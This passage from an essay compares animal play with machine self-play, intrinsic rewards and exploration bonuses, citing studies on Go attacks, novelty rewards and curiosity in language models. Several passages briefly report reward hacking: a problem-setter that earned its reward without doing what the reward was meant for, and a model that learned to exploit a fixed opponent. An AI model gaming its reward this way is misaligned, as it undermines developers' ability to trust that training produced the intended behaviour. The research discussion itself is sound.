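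The model earns one reward for solving problems and another for setting good ones. To calculate the second, the system has the model try each problem several times. If it always succeeds or always fails, the reward for setting the problem is zero. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeeded. With eight attempts, a problem earns 0.875 if the model solves it once, 0.5 if four times, and 0.125 if seven times. The formula therefore favors the hardest problems that the model can solve at all, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring moderate difficulty. R-Zero, a similar system described in *Learning What to Practice* (2026), rewards the problem-setter when the solver is uncertain, which should favor problems that the solver gets right about half the time. Without being rewarded for it, the Japanese macaques that played with the puppet buttons also came to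 prefer the middle of the range.

A small programming model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent after this training, though it had practiced only on programs. Comparable models trained on human-made coding problems gained less than one point in mathematics on average. Across mathematics and programming together, the first model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-made problems.

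"Zero" refers only to the exercises. The model had already learned to read and program from human writing, so these results don't show that self-play can replace human records. Cowsik, Dolev and Li (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tested this more directly with two networks that started from random settings. One network writes programs that generate sequences of data, and the other learns to predict the sequences. Neither trains on natural data, yet the second network's predictions of natural data improved steadily as the researchers used more computing power. They call this an initial proof of concept, and the network is still far from being able to hold a conversation.

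In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) also trained language models by having them play against themselves at tic-tac-toe, a very simple kind of poker and a negotiation game. One small model's average on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0 to 44.5 percent, although the games had no connection with the tests. Poker alone raised it to 43.4 percent, while imitating 25,000 games from a stronger model raised it to only 39.7 percent. Practice against an opponent that never changed failed, because the model learned to exploit that opponent's habits. A model that had already learned to follow instructions gained only 2 points from self-play, so the larger gains may partly reflect a model learning to use abilities it already had.

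More practice of this kind doesn't always produce more improvement. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the problems a model sets itself become alike early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving, and that the usual measures of variety don't detect the change. Keeping the problems varied raised a larger model's scores by an average of 4.4 points. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), many problems look new but require the same reasoning as earlier ones, and the system can return to old kinds of problem because it checks for repetition only within the current batch. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research that attributes a plateau to a problem-setter that earned its reward without doing what the reward was for.

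Kittens find variety more easily than a model that practices alone, because the wind moves leaves and littermates act independently. The model has to generate all the variety itself, so some newer systems bring in outside material. SPICE, for example, takes its questions from documents.

### What these methods share with animal play

Self-play is safe, since AlphaZero can lose millions of games without harm. It is repetitive but varied, because noise and the changing network keep the games from being identical. It also provides a partner of matched skill more reliably than a litter does, because AlphaZero's opponent always improves exactly as fast as AlphaZero, while a kitten may outgrow its sister and make their wrestling lopsided.

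Self-play meets some of Burghardt's criteria for play. The training games differ from serious ones, since AlphaZero spent about 40 milliseconds on each move in its chess training games and a minute on each move in its matches. AlphaZero also repeats the games with variations. But it doesn't play them spontaneously or for their own sake, as his second criterion requires, because it cannot choose a different game or stop.

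Zhao and colleagues' model has more choice because it writes its own problems, but they decided what makes a problem good, and all the model's choices serve that standard. A kitten playing with a leaf can switch to a piece of string or stop playing and sleep.

A playmate's freedom to stop may affect what an animal learns from play. A puppy that bites too hard loses its playmate, so it has to learn to hold back to keep the game going. AlphaZero's opponent cannot quit, and the program has no reason to go easy on it. If play teaches animals how to treat a partner who might leave, this kind of self-play will not teach that.

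### Beaten by a bad player

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program that trained by self-play, plays far better than any human. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that beats it. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not detect that the ring is in danger. The attacker won 97 percent of its games against one version of KataGo, although amateurs can beat the attacker. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

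Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. KataGo's developers had already tried the first, which was to begin a small fraction of the training games from positions like those in the attack. KataGo then reliably beat the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new one that won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker exploited a different mistake, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and won 91 percent of its games against an earlier version that searched 512 positions per move.

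The second repair, an arms race, made KataGo harder to attack but did not make it safe. The researchers trained KataGo against an attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, repeating this for nine rounds. The final KataGo reliably beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 42 percent of the time at 65,536 positions per move. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing that KataGo had used, won 81 percent of its games at 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent at 4,096.

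For the third repair, the researchers trained a Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case the original design had caused the blind spot. The new program lost 78 percent of its games to an attacker that used a ring.

Since the new design had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. AlphaZero-style programs always face an opponent that evaluates positions exactly as they do, so if one side misevaluates a ring, the other side doesn't exploit the error. The researchers suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but had not tested whether this would remove the weakness.

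Partners can expose the same problem. Researchers study teamwork with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players cooperate to prepare meals. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an agent that had trained with a copy of itself scored 240 points with that copy, but only 4.6 with a partner chosen to expose its weaknesses. The method that found this partner is designed to exclude partners that simply sabotage the cooking, so the low score suggests the agent could not adapt to a different way of working.

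The theory that play trains animals for the unexpected would predict these failures in a player that never deliberately puts itself in awkward positions. AlphaZero tries to win from both sides, so it rarely reaches positions a good player would avoid, except through random noise. KataGo's developers started games from awkward positions, but only after someone found the weakness.

An attacking program is a better source of surprises, but in the nine-round arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. A young meerkat gets surprises from its littermates without anyone having to train an attacker. But biologists haven't yet shown that meerkats that play more cope better with surprises, so the comparison shows a gap in self-play without proving that animal play fills it.

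### Does copying make individual practice unnecessary?

In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, Branwen claims that copying can replace practice. His examples of robots that adapt within seconds support this, at least for bodies and surfaces that differ in ways that also varied during training. AlphaZero supports it for fixed games, since a copy already knows everything the original learned about chess.

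The evidence is less favorable when an agent meets something its training left out. Copying KataGo also copies its blind spot, and a copy that doesn't learn during use will keep losing to the same ring trick. A person who had lost to it once or twice would become suspicious. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update while an attacker is still searching for a weakness, which would be a form of learning during use.

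Some systems already learn in this way, although their networks may not change. The virtual-city agents in *SimWorld Studio* (2026) store strategies at several levels, from single steps to whole tasks, and look them up as they work. Another system, SESA, turns failed searches into skills that the model can use later. Branwen could accept both, since his robots share their experience. One robot could learn about the ring and pass the lesson to every other copy.

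So there is good evidence that copying is not always enough, but much weaker evidence that agents need to play, since an agent can also learn on site by doing its job. Play would be better where mistakes on the job are dangerous and the simulation leaves out something important. A robot that lifts hospital patients should not experiment on them, but it could practice with a dummy in the same ward at night. If the robot chose what to try, its practice would be close to the kitten's play with the leaf.

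### Testing whether free play adds anything

Researchers could divide identical agents into three groups and give every agent the same amount of computing. The first group would follow a curriculum designed by engineers. The second would set its own goals and drop them at will. Each agent in the third would receive the same tasks, in the same order, that an agent in the second group had chosen. The third group is necessary because agents that choose their own goals might do better only because their tasks are more varied, and engineers could supply varied tasks without giving agents any freedom.

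The researchers would then test copies of all the agents in situations nobody had in mind during training, including unfamiliar partners and attackers trained afterward on a fixed budget. They could borrow part of the design of *SimWorld Studio*, which varies the number of training environments from 1 to 30 while keeping total practice attempts at 200. This would show how much of any benefit comes from variety in the environments.

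If the free agents did better than both other groups, choosing and stopping would have taught them something that engineered practice had not. If the free agents and the agents given the same tasks did equally well, and both did better than the agents with the engineered curriculum, the benefit would come from the tasks, and engineers could copy those without letting agents choose or stop. If all three groups did equally well, Branwen's case against play would be stronger, at least for the abilities tested.

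The free agents would need some motive for choosing one goal over another, such as an exploration bonus, an extra reward for novelty. A poorly designed bonus could ruin the test, because the agents might learn only to collect it.

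## Why evolution uses pleasure, and whether a designer needs to

An agent that sets its own goals needs something to guide its choices, and in animals, feelings do this. A young animal eats what tastes sweet, investigates what looks new and later seeks mates, without any idea of leaving offspring.

An animal that aimed directly at having offspring would have to work out how each berry or stranger would affect the number of its descendants, and hardly any animal could do that. Its genes cannot hold the answer for each case, because they are fixed before it meets its first berry. But over thousands of generations, sweet things usually contained calories, so animals that liked sweetness tended to leave more young.

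In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky points out that the taste for sugar and fat once led people to the scarcest foods. Calories are now plentiful in rich countries, but the taste has not changed, and a scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors ate. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* says that if taste buds adjusted to maximize fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would come to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

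The pleasure of novelty seems to be innate too. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned to link exploring with food or safety. Hungry rats sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, and they will even cross an electrified grid to reach one. These findings count against psychologists' earlier view that animals explore only because they have learned that link.

Feelings also let animals handle situations that their ancestors never met. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* contrasts feelings with fixed behaviors, such as growing toward light. People have no evolved instinct to open a fridge and eat a slice of cheese, but hunger leads them to work out how to do it.

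### Choosing a reward for a learner

Computer scientists have a mathematical version of this idea. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward, which is simply a number. Engineers usually reward exactly what they want. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the designer's aim and the learner's reward as separate things, and ask which reward serves the aim best:

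r* = the r in R that maximizes E[F(h)]

- F is what the designer cares about, expressed as a score. For evolution, it would be the number of surviving young.
- R is the set of rewards the designer could give the learner, and r is one of them. R includes the reward that simply copies F.
- h is the history of one learner's whole life, which depends on the learner, its reward and its surroundings.
- E means the average over the environments the learner might be born into, and over chance events in its life.
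- r* is the best reward, the one whose learners score highest on F.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a simulated bird. It lives for 10,000 steps on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square. F is the number of worms eaten.

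The reward has two parts, one for eating and one for novelty. The novelty part equals 1 - 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action on that square. It is 0 if the bird took the same action there one step ago, 0.5 if two steps ago and 0.9 if ten. The researchers searched for the weights on the two parts that produced the best-fed birds.

| Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten |
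|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird with no reward moves at random, and still eats far more than the bird rewarded only for eating worms. The second bird plans by predicting what will happen next, but its predictions ignore where it has already looked, so it expects food where it found food before and gets stuck. The best reward gives the bird 0.89 for doing something for the first time in ten steps, about six times what eating adds. That bird searches the corridors systematically and eats the worms it comes across.

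A useful proxy can also be too strong. In an experiment from the 2009 paper, an agent scored only by eating, but could not eat while thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best food-only one penalized thirst, although drinking added nothing to the score. A modest penalty worked best. With some other reward functions, the agent got so much reward for not being thirsty that it drank when it should have been eating.

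### What happens when the learner gets smarter

The bird needs its taste for novelty because it plans badly. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this by letting a similar bird see the worm and varying how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that could not plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. A bird that planned eight or more steps ahead, far enough to reach any worm, did best with a reward for worms alone. For birds in between, adding a reward for novelty helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning.

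Other limitations call for other feelings. One of their grids had a dark room in the middle, made of two squares the agent could not tell apart. An agent rewarded only for worms kept going in and coming out on the same side, because it expected to come out sometimes on the other. The best reward was closer to unease than to curiosity. It penalized places where the agent's predictions had been poor, so the agent took the long way around and ate more than six times as much as the one rewarded only for worms.

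Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's aim. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about evolution. They argued that an agent would do best by simply wanting descendants if it fully understood how the world works, but that without that understanding it benefits from wanting things like food and sex.

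These are toy worlds, and eight steps of planning is effectively unlimited only on a tiny grid. But the results suggest that each side of the dispute over curiosity is right about a different kind of agent.

### Rewards that fade

A designer may want an agent to learn faster without giving it a new goal. Suppose a robot earns a point for reaching its charger, and an engineer adds a point for every step toward it. The robot can then earn a point on every second step by pacing back and forth, and never dock.

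Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every situation s a number, Φ(s), called its potential, and pays a bonus for moving from s to the next situation s′:

bonus = γΦ(s′) - Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount, a number up to 1; the lower it is, the less later rewards count. If γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the charger, a step closer earns 1 and a step away loses 1, so pacing back and forth earns nothing. Along any route the intermediate potentials cancel, so the total bonus depends only on where the robot starts and ends. This method, called potential-based shaping, therefore leaves the best behavior unchanged. Without knowing more about the environment, a designer can't be sure that any other kind of bonus will do the same.

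Later research showed that such a bonus has the same effect as giving the learner better initial guesses, which experience eventually replaces. Shaping therefore suits a learner that would find a good plan without it, given enough time. It would not help the bird in the corridors, whose best plan for getting worms stayed bad however long it learned. The bird needed a lasting taste for novelty, which is also what psychologists mean by an intrinsic reward.

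### Does a good planner need pleasure?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It that pleasure is not a basic part of thinking. The chess program Stockfish beats the best humans without being happy or sad. Theories of prediction and planning do not involve pleasure or pain, so nobody saw a need to build them in. They suggest that pain probably began as a reflex that pulled a limb away from damage, and that evolution later built this into a general signal meaning "Don't Do That Again". A machine that scores possible outcomes could do without the signal, because when an action turned out worse than predicted, it would change its prediction and plan differently next time.

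Stockfish is a good counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires enjoyment, but weaker evidence that capable agents need no proxies at all. It usually cannot search to the end of the game, so it scores the positions it can reach by estimating who will win from them. The score guides it toward a result it cannot yet calculate, which is part of what pleasure does for an animal. But Stockfish has no goal of reaching good positions apart from winning.

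AlphaZero supports Yudkowsky and Soares more strongly, since it learned which positions were promising from the results of its games alone. But it had millions of games to learn from and knew the rules perfectly. A robot nurse or a research agent will have far less practice and may wait months to find out whether a decision was right.

A designer may also create proxies without intending to. One way is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, like the problem-setter in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. Another is for the system to learn a goal that matches the reward in training but not elsewhere. Something like this happened to Liu and colleagues' model when it practiced against an unchanging opponent.

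Neither case shows that the model values the proxy for its own sake. Researchers could test this by putting such a model where the habit no longer brings reward and seeing whether it gives up other rewards to keep the habit. Even if it did, the proxy would not have to resemble fun, because training could attach a model to anything that happened to go along with reward.

### What boredom may be for

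Boredom seems an odd thing to have evolved, since it makes people worse at what they are doing. Most models of learning leave it out, so they would predict that someone who practices for 14 hours straight ends up as good as someone who practices for an hour a day over two weeks.

Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, propose that boredom and mental fatigue track opportunity costs, the value of what a person gives up by continuing a task. In their account, fatigue signals that it would be worth stopping to think over what has already happened, and boredom signals that it would be worth trying something else. They reject the older idea that fatigue means the brain is running out of fuel, because vision uses a lot of the brain's glucose and recognizing faces would then be more tiring than arithmetic.

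In this account of boredom, the value of trying something else is based on a standard rule that adds a bonus to each option's expected reward. The bonus is √(2 ln n / nᵢ), where n is the number of choices so far and nᵢ is how often the person has chosen that option. Suppose someone has made 100 choices between two puzzles, 90 of them for the first. The first puzzle's bonus is about 0.32 and the second's is about 0.96. If the first gives an average reward of 0.8 and the second only 0.3, the totals are 1.12 and 1.26, so the person should switch to the second. The person feels this difference as boredom with the first puzzle.

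*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* offers some direct evidence. In its three experiments, people felt more bored when their surroundings offered little useful information, and more bored people explored more. This doesn't prove that boredom made them explore, since a lack of information could have caused both. Even if the theory is right, a machine could calculate the same numbers and switch puzzles at the same moment without finding the first one tedious.

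### Agents that evolve without a reward

Machines might develop drives that nobody chose if they evolved as animals did. *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes an experiment by Joseph Bejjani, Aaron Walsman and others at Harvard's Kempner Institute. Thousands of simulated agents, each with a small neural network, wander a grid looking for food and water. They receive no reward and do not learn. Agents that gather enough food and water reproduce, and their offspring's networks mutate at random.

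Where food was far from water, agents with good sensors evolved to make long journeys between the two. Sensor quality also affected whether agents evolved to fight. Useful behaviors often appeared and then died out in small worlds but lasted in large ones.

John mentions no play, and these agents have little use for a drive like the bird's. The bird learned from reward during its life, but these agents' networks are fixed at birth, so their responses are built in. An agent that heads for the sea when its water runs low might still have something like thirst in its network, but John describes no test for it.

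*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) comes closer, because its simulated agents inherit their rewards, with mutations. The agents evolved a smaller reward for moving where food was sparser. This is a rare test of the permanent shortage that Bostrom imagines, and the result supports him, at least for the pleasure of movement. The reward also shrank when the food moved periodically, though one might expect a liking for movement to help there. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than rewards for normal food. If that holds more widely, pleasures with only a minor benefit, possibly including play, would be the first to disappear.

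### When a designer would want proxies

A designer has the most reason to add a proxy when the agent has little time to learn, can't plan far ahead or sees only part of its surroundings. After training, copies of the finished network don't need the proxy unless they keep learning while in use.

Finding the right proxy is also hard. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards for an agent on a grid of 36 squares, and advise designers against guessing at rewards by hand.

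That agent came closer to play than any other in these experiments. Its grid had two boxes that could contain food, but they were always empty for the first half of its life. The best reward still made it run back and forth opening them, which an observer might well have called play. When food finally appeared, the agent already knew how to reach the boxes and open them.

Its reward for opening an empty box was -0.01, compared with -0.05 for doing nothing useful. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best behavior unchanged, so a designer could make all the numbers positive and the ideal agent would open the same boxes. We therefore can't tell from the mathematics whether such an agent enjoys itself, is escaping something unpleasant or feels nothing, although the original numbers look more like relief than fun.

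Competition would not settle that either, because rivals would notice only how well the agent performed. A firm would keep the taste for novelty as long as it cost less than the extra planning that could replace it.

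## Curiosity as a reward in machine learning

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learning program for observations it had failed to predict. Engineers have since tried many versions of this idea and mostly judged them by whether the program's score went up. Their results therefore show how a reward for novelty fares when engineers select programs for performance.

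### Four exploration bonuses

Like the reward that Singh and colleagues gave their simulated bird, an exploration bonus comes on top of the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

β is a number that sets how much novelty counts. The bonuses differ in how they measure novelty, and the simplest one counts visits:

bonus = 1/√N

N is the number of times the agent has been in its present situation, so the first visit pays 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Counting breaks down in a video game, where hardly any screen repeats exactly. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the count with a "pseudo-count". A model estimates how likely each screen is, and the pseudo-count depends on how much the estimate rises once the agent has seen the screen:

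pseudo-count = ρ(1 - ρ′) / (ρ′ - ρ)

ρ is the estimate before the agent sees the screen and ρ′ the estimate after. If the estimate jumps from 1 percent to 2 percent, the pseudo-count is about 1, as if the agent had seen such a screen once before. If it moves only from 1 percent to 1.01 percent, the pseudo-count is about 99.

Schmidhuber's original bonus was prediction error. The agent learns to predict what will follow each action, and the bonus is larger the less likely it thought the actual result:

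bonus = -log p(result)

Random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, also rewards errors, but they are errors about something meaningless. One neural network, f, has random settings that never change. A second network, g, trains to copy f's output on the screens the agent sees, and the bonus is the size of its mistake:

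bonus = ‖g(s) - f(s)‖²

The copy is less accurate on new screens than on familiar ones, so its error works as a measure of novelty and takes little extra computation.

Also in 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress. This bonus is the improvement in the agent's prediction of a result once it has learned from that result:

bonus = log p(result), after learning - log p(result), before learning

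A small example shows how much these bonuses can differ. Suppose an agent can press a switch or flip a coin. The switch always turns on a lamp, but the agent doesn't know that. It estimates the chance that a press will light the lamp as (times lit + 1) / (presses + 2), which gives 1/2 before the first press and 2/3 before the second. It already knows that the coin is fair. The last two columns are in bits (base-2 logarithms).

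| | Visit count | Prediction error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, 1st press | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Switch, 10th press | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Switch, 100th press | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Coin, 1st flip | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin, 10th flip | 0.32 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin, 100th flip | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |

An agent rewarded only with visit bonuses would alternate between pressing the switch and flipping the coin. One rewarded for prediction error would soon stop pressing the switch and flip the coin forever. One rewarded for learning progress would press the switch until it had almost nothing left to learn and never flip the coin.

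### The noisy television

Researchers call the coin flipper's mistake the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that sits in front of a television showing random static because it can never predict the next picture. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove for an ideal learner that

average prediction error = information gained about the world + randomness of the result

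For the coin, the information is 0 and the randomness is 1 bit. Learning only ever reduces the first term. Learning progress avoids the trap because pure noise never improves a prediction. (If the agent had to find out whether the coin was fair, flipping it would bring some progress at first, but less and less.)

Random network distillation avoids part of the problem. The target the agent learns to predict is always the same for a given picture, so flipping a coin stops producing a reward once the agent has learned both faces. A television that always shows new pictures might still keep the agent watching.

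Elmoznino and colleagues compared prediction error and learning progress as rewards in the code-breaking game Mastermind. They trained one network to predict the answers to random guesses and froze it, then trained another to choose guesses, calculating its reward only from the first network's predictions. In the ordinary game, the two rewards worked about equally well. The researchers then changed the game so that any peg of one color turned into a random one before scoring. The guesser rewarded for prediction error now did worse than random guessing, while those rewarded for learning progress still did well. In another task, a network had to estimate an unknown surface from measurements that were noisier in some places than others. When it was rewarded for prediction error, its reward rose during training but its measurements became less useful.

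### Bonuses that fade

Rewards based on visit counts or random network distillation fade as the world becomes familiar, and rewards for learning progress fade as the agent runs out of things to learn. Rewards for prediction error fade only where the world is predictable. The reward that Singh and colleagues gave their bird never fades, because it depends on the time since the last visit, not the number of visits.

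As the novelty bonus fades, the task reward eventually takes over, but how long that takes depends on β, the bonus's weight. Suppose one corridor gives a reward of 0.1 per visit and is no longer novel, while another corridor is empty. With a visit-count bonus and β at 1, the empty corridor's bonus drops to 0.1 after 100 visits. With β at 10, that takes 10,000 visits. An agent with β set too high inspects empty corridors for most of its training, while one with β set too low hardly explores.

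### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge was for years the standard test of exploration. To score its first points, a player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, jump past an enemy and climb another ladder to a golden key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN, an Atari program that explored by occasionally acting at random, scored 0 after 200 million frames. Even if the route took only ten exact choices from 18 joystick actions, a player acting at random would get them all right about once in 3.6 trillion tries. A human expert scores 4,367, according to *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017).

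Exploration bonuses seemed to solve the problem of sparse rewards. In 2016, researchers tested a bonus based on pseudo-counts on five hard games and reported quick progress, especially on Montezuma's Revenge. In 2017, an agent with a novelty bonus learned the way to the key in that game. After a few more games, it began going in the opposite direction to earn the bonus, and explored further. Burda and colleagues then reported the first program to beat the average human at the game without copying human players or reading the game's internal data. It occasionally finished the first level.

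Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested how much of this progress came from the bonuses by keeping the learning algorithm the same and changing only the bonus. The recent bonuses brought no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge or on a set of seven hard games. On easier games, agents with bonuses sometimes did worse than agents that took an occasional random action.

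Other changes may therefore explain part of the earlier gains. The pseudo-count researchers had also changed how their agent learned from reward, and reported that this helped with or without the bonus. Burda and colleagues had introduced their bonus together with a new way of combining the two kinds of reward.

Recordings of human play also turned out to be a strong substitute. Ape-X DQfD, a program that learned partly from an expert's recorded games, beat the first level too. Learning from such recordings is the first item on Branwen's list of ways to do without curiosity, although the comparison isn't fair, since the expert had already found the key.

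### What is new to a language model?

An Atari agent starts untrained, so at first everything is new to it. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, and it acts by writing words, so engineers who want to reward it for novelty have to decide what counts as new.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares existing ways to measure novelty in a language model's output. Some methods give a bonus for unlikely words, which takes little computing, but a model can collect the bonus by writing nonsense. Others judge a whole line of reasoning, for example with pseudo-counts that penalize repetition. Nobody knows whether these measures capture new ideas or only new wording, and nobody has compared the methods on a shared test.

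A method called Intuitor rewards a model only for confidence in its answers, not for novelty. Another method, DACE, rewards confidence on easy problems and penalizes it on hard ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that when a model has already read so much, its confidence may be a more natural guide than novelty to whether it needs to explore further.

A bonus can also distort what a model learns about the task. In a common training method called GRPO, the model answers the same problem several times, and each answer is scored by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If a model answers six times and gets three right, earning one point for each right answer and none for the others, the right answers score +1 and the wrong ones -1. If one of the right answers also earns an extra point for using an unusual method, it scores +1.79, but the other two right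 answers drop to +0.45. The model then gets less than half as much credit for an ordinary correct answer.

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *ExTra* by adding the bonus after the calculation. They also pay it only for correct answers:

bonus = 1 - (similarity to the most similar earlier answer), if the answer is correct; otherwise 0

This bonus alone raised a small model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 4.0 points compared with ordinary training. With a second technique, which restarts hard problems from a promising intermediate step, accuracy rose from 47.1 to 52.0 percent. Given 16 attempts at each problem, the model solved 73.2 percent instead of 66.4, which suggests it had learned more varied ways to reach an answer. A different small model gained only 1 point on single attempts.

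Another method, i-MENTOR, does the opposite and rewards novelty only when the answer is wrong. Hu and colleagues' method is meant to give a model several ways to succeed, while i-MENTOR steers a model away from approaches that have already failed. Neither method rewards the model for learning about the world, and people choose the problems in both.

### Learning without a reward

Rats that explore a maze without food learn their way around it, and their performance jumps once food appears. Blodgett found this in the 1920s, and Tolman, who later confirmed it, called it latent learning. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for a counterpart in language models. They first had each model answer mathematics problems and trained it to make all its answers more likely, without checking whether they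 were correct. They then trained the same models in the usual way, with a reward for correct answers.

The first stage helped, sometimes a lot. One model with 8 billion parameters raised its average score on six tests from 9.4 to 22.3 percent. After the second stage it reached 41.3 percent, compared with 40.6 percent for a version that received rewards throughout. Across six models, starting without rewards gave an advantage of 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points.

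Those gains are small, and scores rose on some tests and fell on others. The comparison also favors the two-stage models. Xiong and colleagues report each model's best average during training, and if each stage ran for the full 500 steps listed in the settings, the two-stage models trained for twice as many steps.

The parallel with the rats is also weak. A rat in a maze encounters new walls and turns, whereas these models saw only their own answers. The training made them more likely to give the answers they already tended to give. That helps if a model's most likely answers tend to be its better ones, and the researchers' mathematical explanation assumes something close to this. The training has more in common with Intuitor's reward for confidence than with curiosity.

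### Choosing what to learn

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared 175 people with five language models, each run 50 times, on a potion-brewing game. In each of 144 rounds, a player chose one of six potions and then guessed its recipe of two or four ingredients. Players then took an unannounced test on all the recipes, for which people got no extra pay. People who tried to learn several recipes had little reason other than interest.

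The researchers measured variety by the entropy of a player's choices, which is 0 if the player always chooses the same potion and 1.79 if the player chooses all six equally often. People averaged 1.67. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.12, because it usually found one recipe and kept using it. It brewed correctly in 87 percent of the practice rounds, compared with 40 percent for people, but got only 22 percent right on the test, compared with 64 percent for people. Its median test score was 17 percent, about what a player who knows one of the six recipes would get.

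Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much more like a curious person. Its variety score was 1.51, and it scored 99 percent on the test. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its test score only to 32 percent, and telling it to act like a human participant made almost no difference.

GPT-5's choice makes sense if the point of the game is to brew potions successfully. GPT-5 had no indication that unused recipes would matter, so by the value-of-information calculation they were worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could learn to allow for surprises like the unannounced test, but GPT-5 did not. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may choose differently. But Gemini's result shows that a language model can spread its effort over several goals without being rewarded for it during the game.

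### Sampling or investigating?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents do not explore out of curiosity. An agent can try many ideas, search the web and run commands, but the network that produces its words stays the same throughout. In their view the agent is drawing varied samples from a fixed source. Schmidhuber is one of the authors, and the paper sets out five requirements based on the tradition that he began:

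1. The agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions. Predicting its own words doesn't count.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes there.
3. It chooses actions partly for how much it expects to learn from them.
4. It keeps what it learned after the observations themselves have dropped out of the limited text it can take in at once.
5. In open-ended work, it decides for itself what to investigate.

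An agent that meets the first four is curious about a subject someone else gave it. Suppose two agents are studying a new material. One thinks up many hypotheses and tests them in no particular order. Only the other is curious by this standard, because it works out what each hypothesis predicts, runs the experiment that would best tell them apart, and uses the result to choose the next experiment.

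Amayuelas and colleagues answer the objection that a language model does learn during a task, because its predictions improve as its text fills up with observations. They accept that this may satisfy the first two requirements, but they say it doesn't make the agent choose actions in order to learn, and the improvement is lost when the text is gone. Elmoznino and colleagues have shown that this kind of learning can at least supply a reward for curiosity, based on how much better a model predicts later events with a given observation than without it. This reward works in tasks like Mastermind, where one guess doesn't affect the answer to the next. They prove that in tasks where actions change the situation, any reward built from a limited number of such predictions will sometimes be an inaccurate measure of how much the agent has learned.

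The second objection is that agents with tools already interact with the world. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that interaction isn't enough, citing research in which agents discovered useful information and then ignored it. The third objection is that reinforcement learning does change the network. They reply that it does so between tasks, too late to guide the current investigation.

The fourth requirement seems the least essential. A man with severe amnesia who gets up to see what is squawking in the bathroom is curious, even if he forgets the answer. The third is more central, and the researchers propose a good test of it, which is to offer an agent two actions that are about equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. A curious agent would, but an agent that calculated the value of information as Yudkowsky and Soares describe would have no preference,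 because it would already have counted the information's value in judging how useful each action was.

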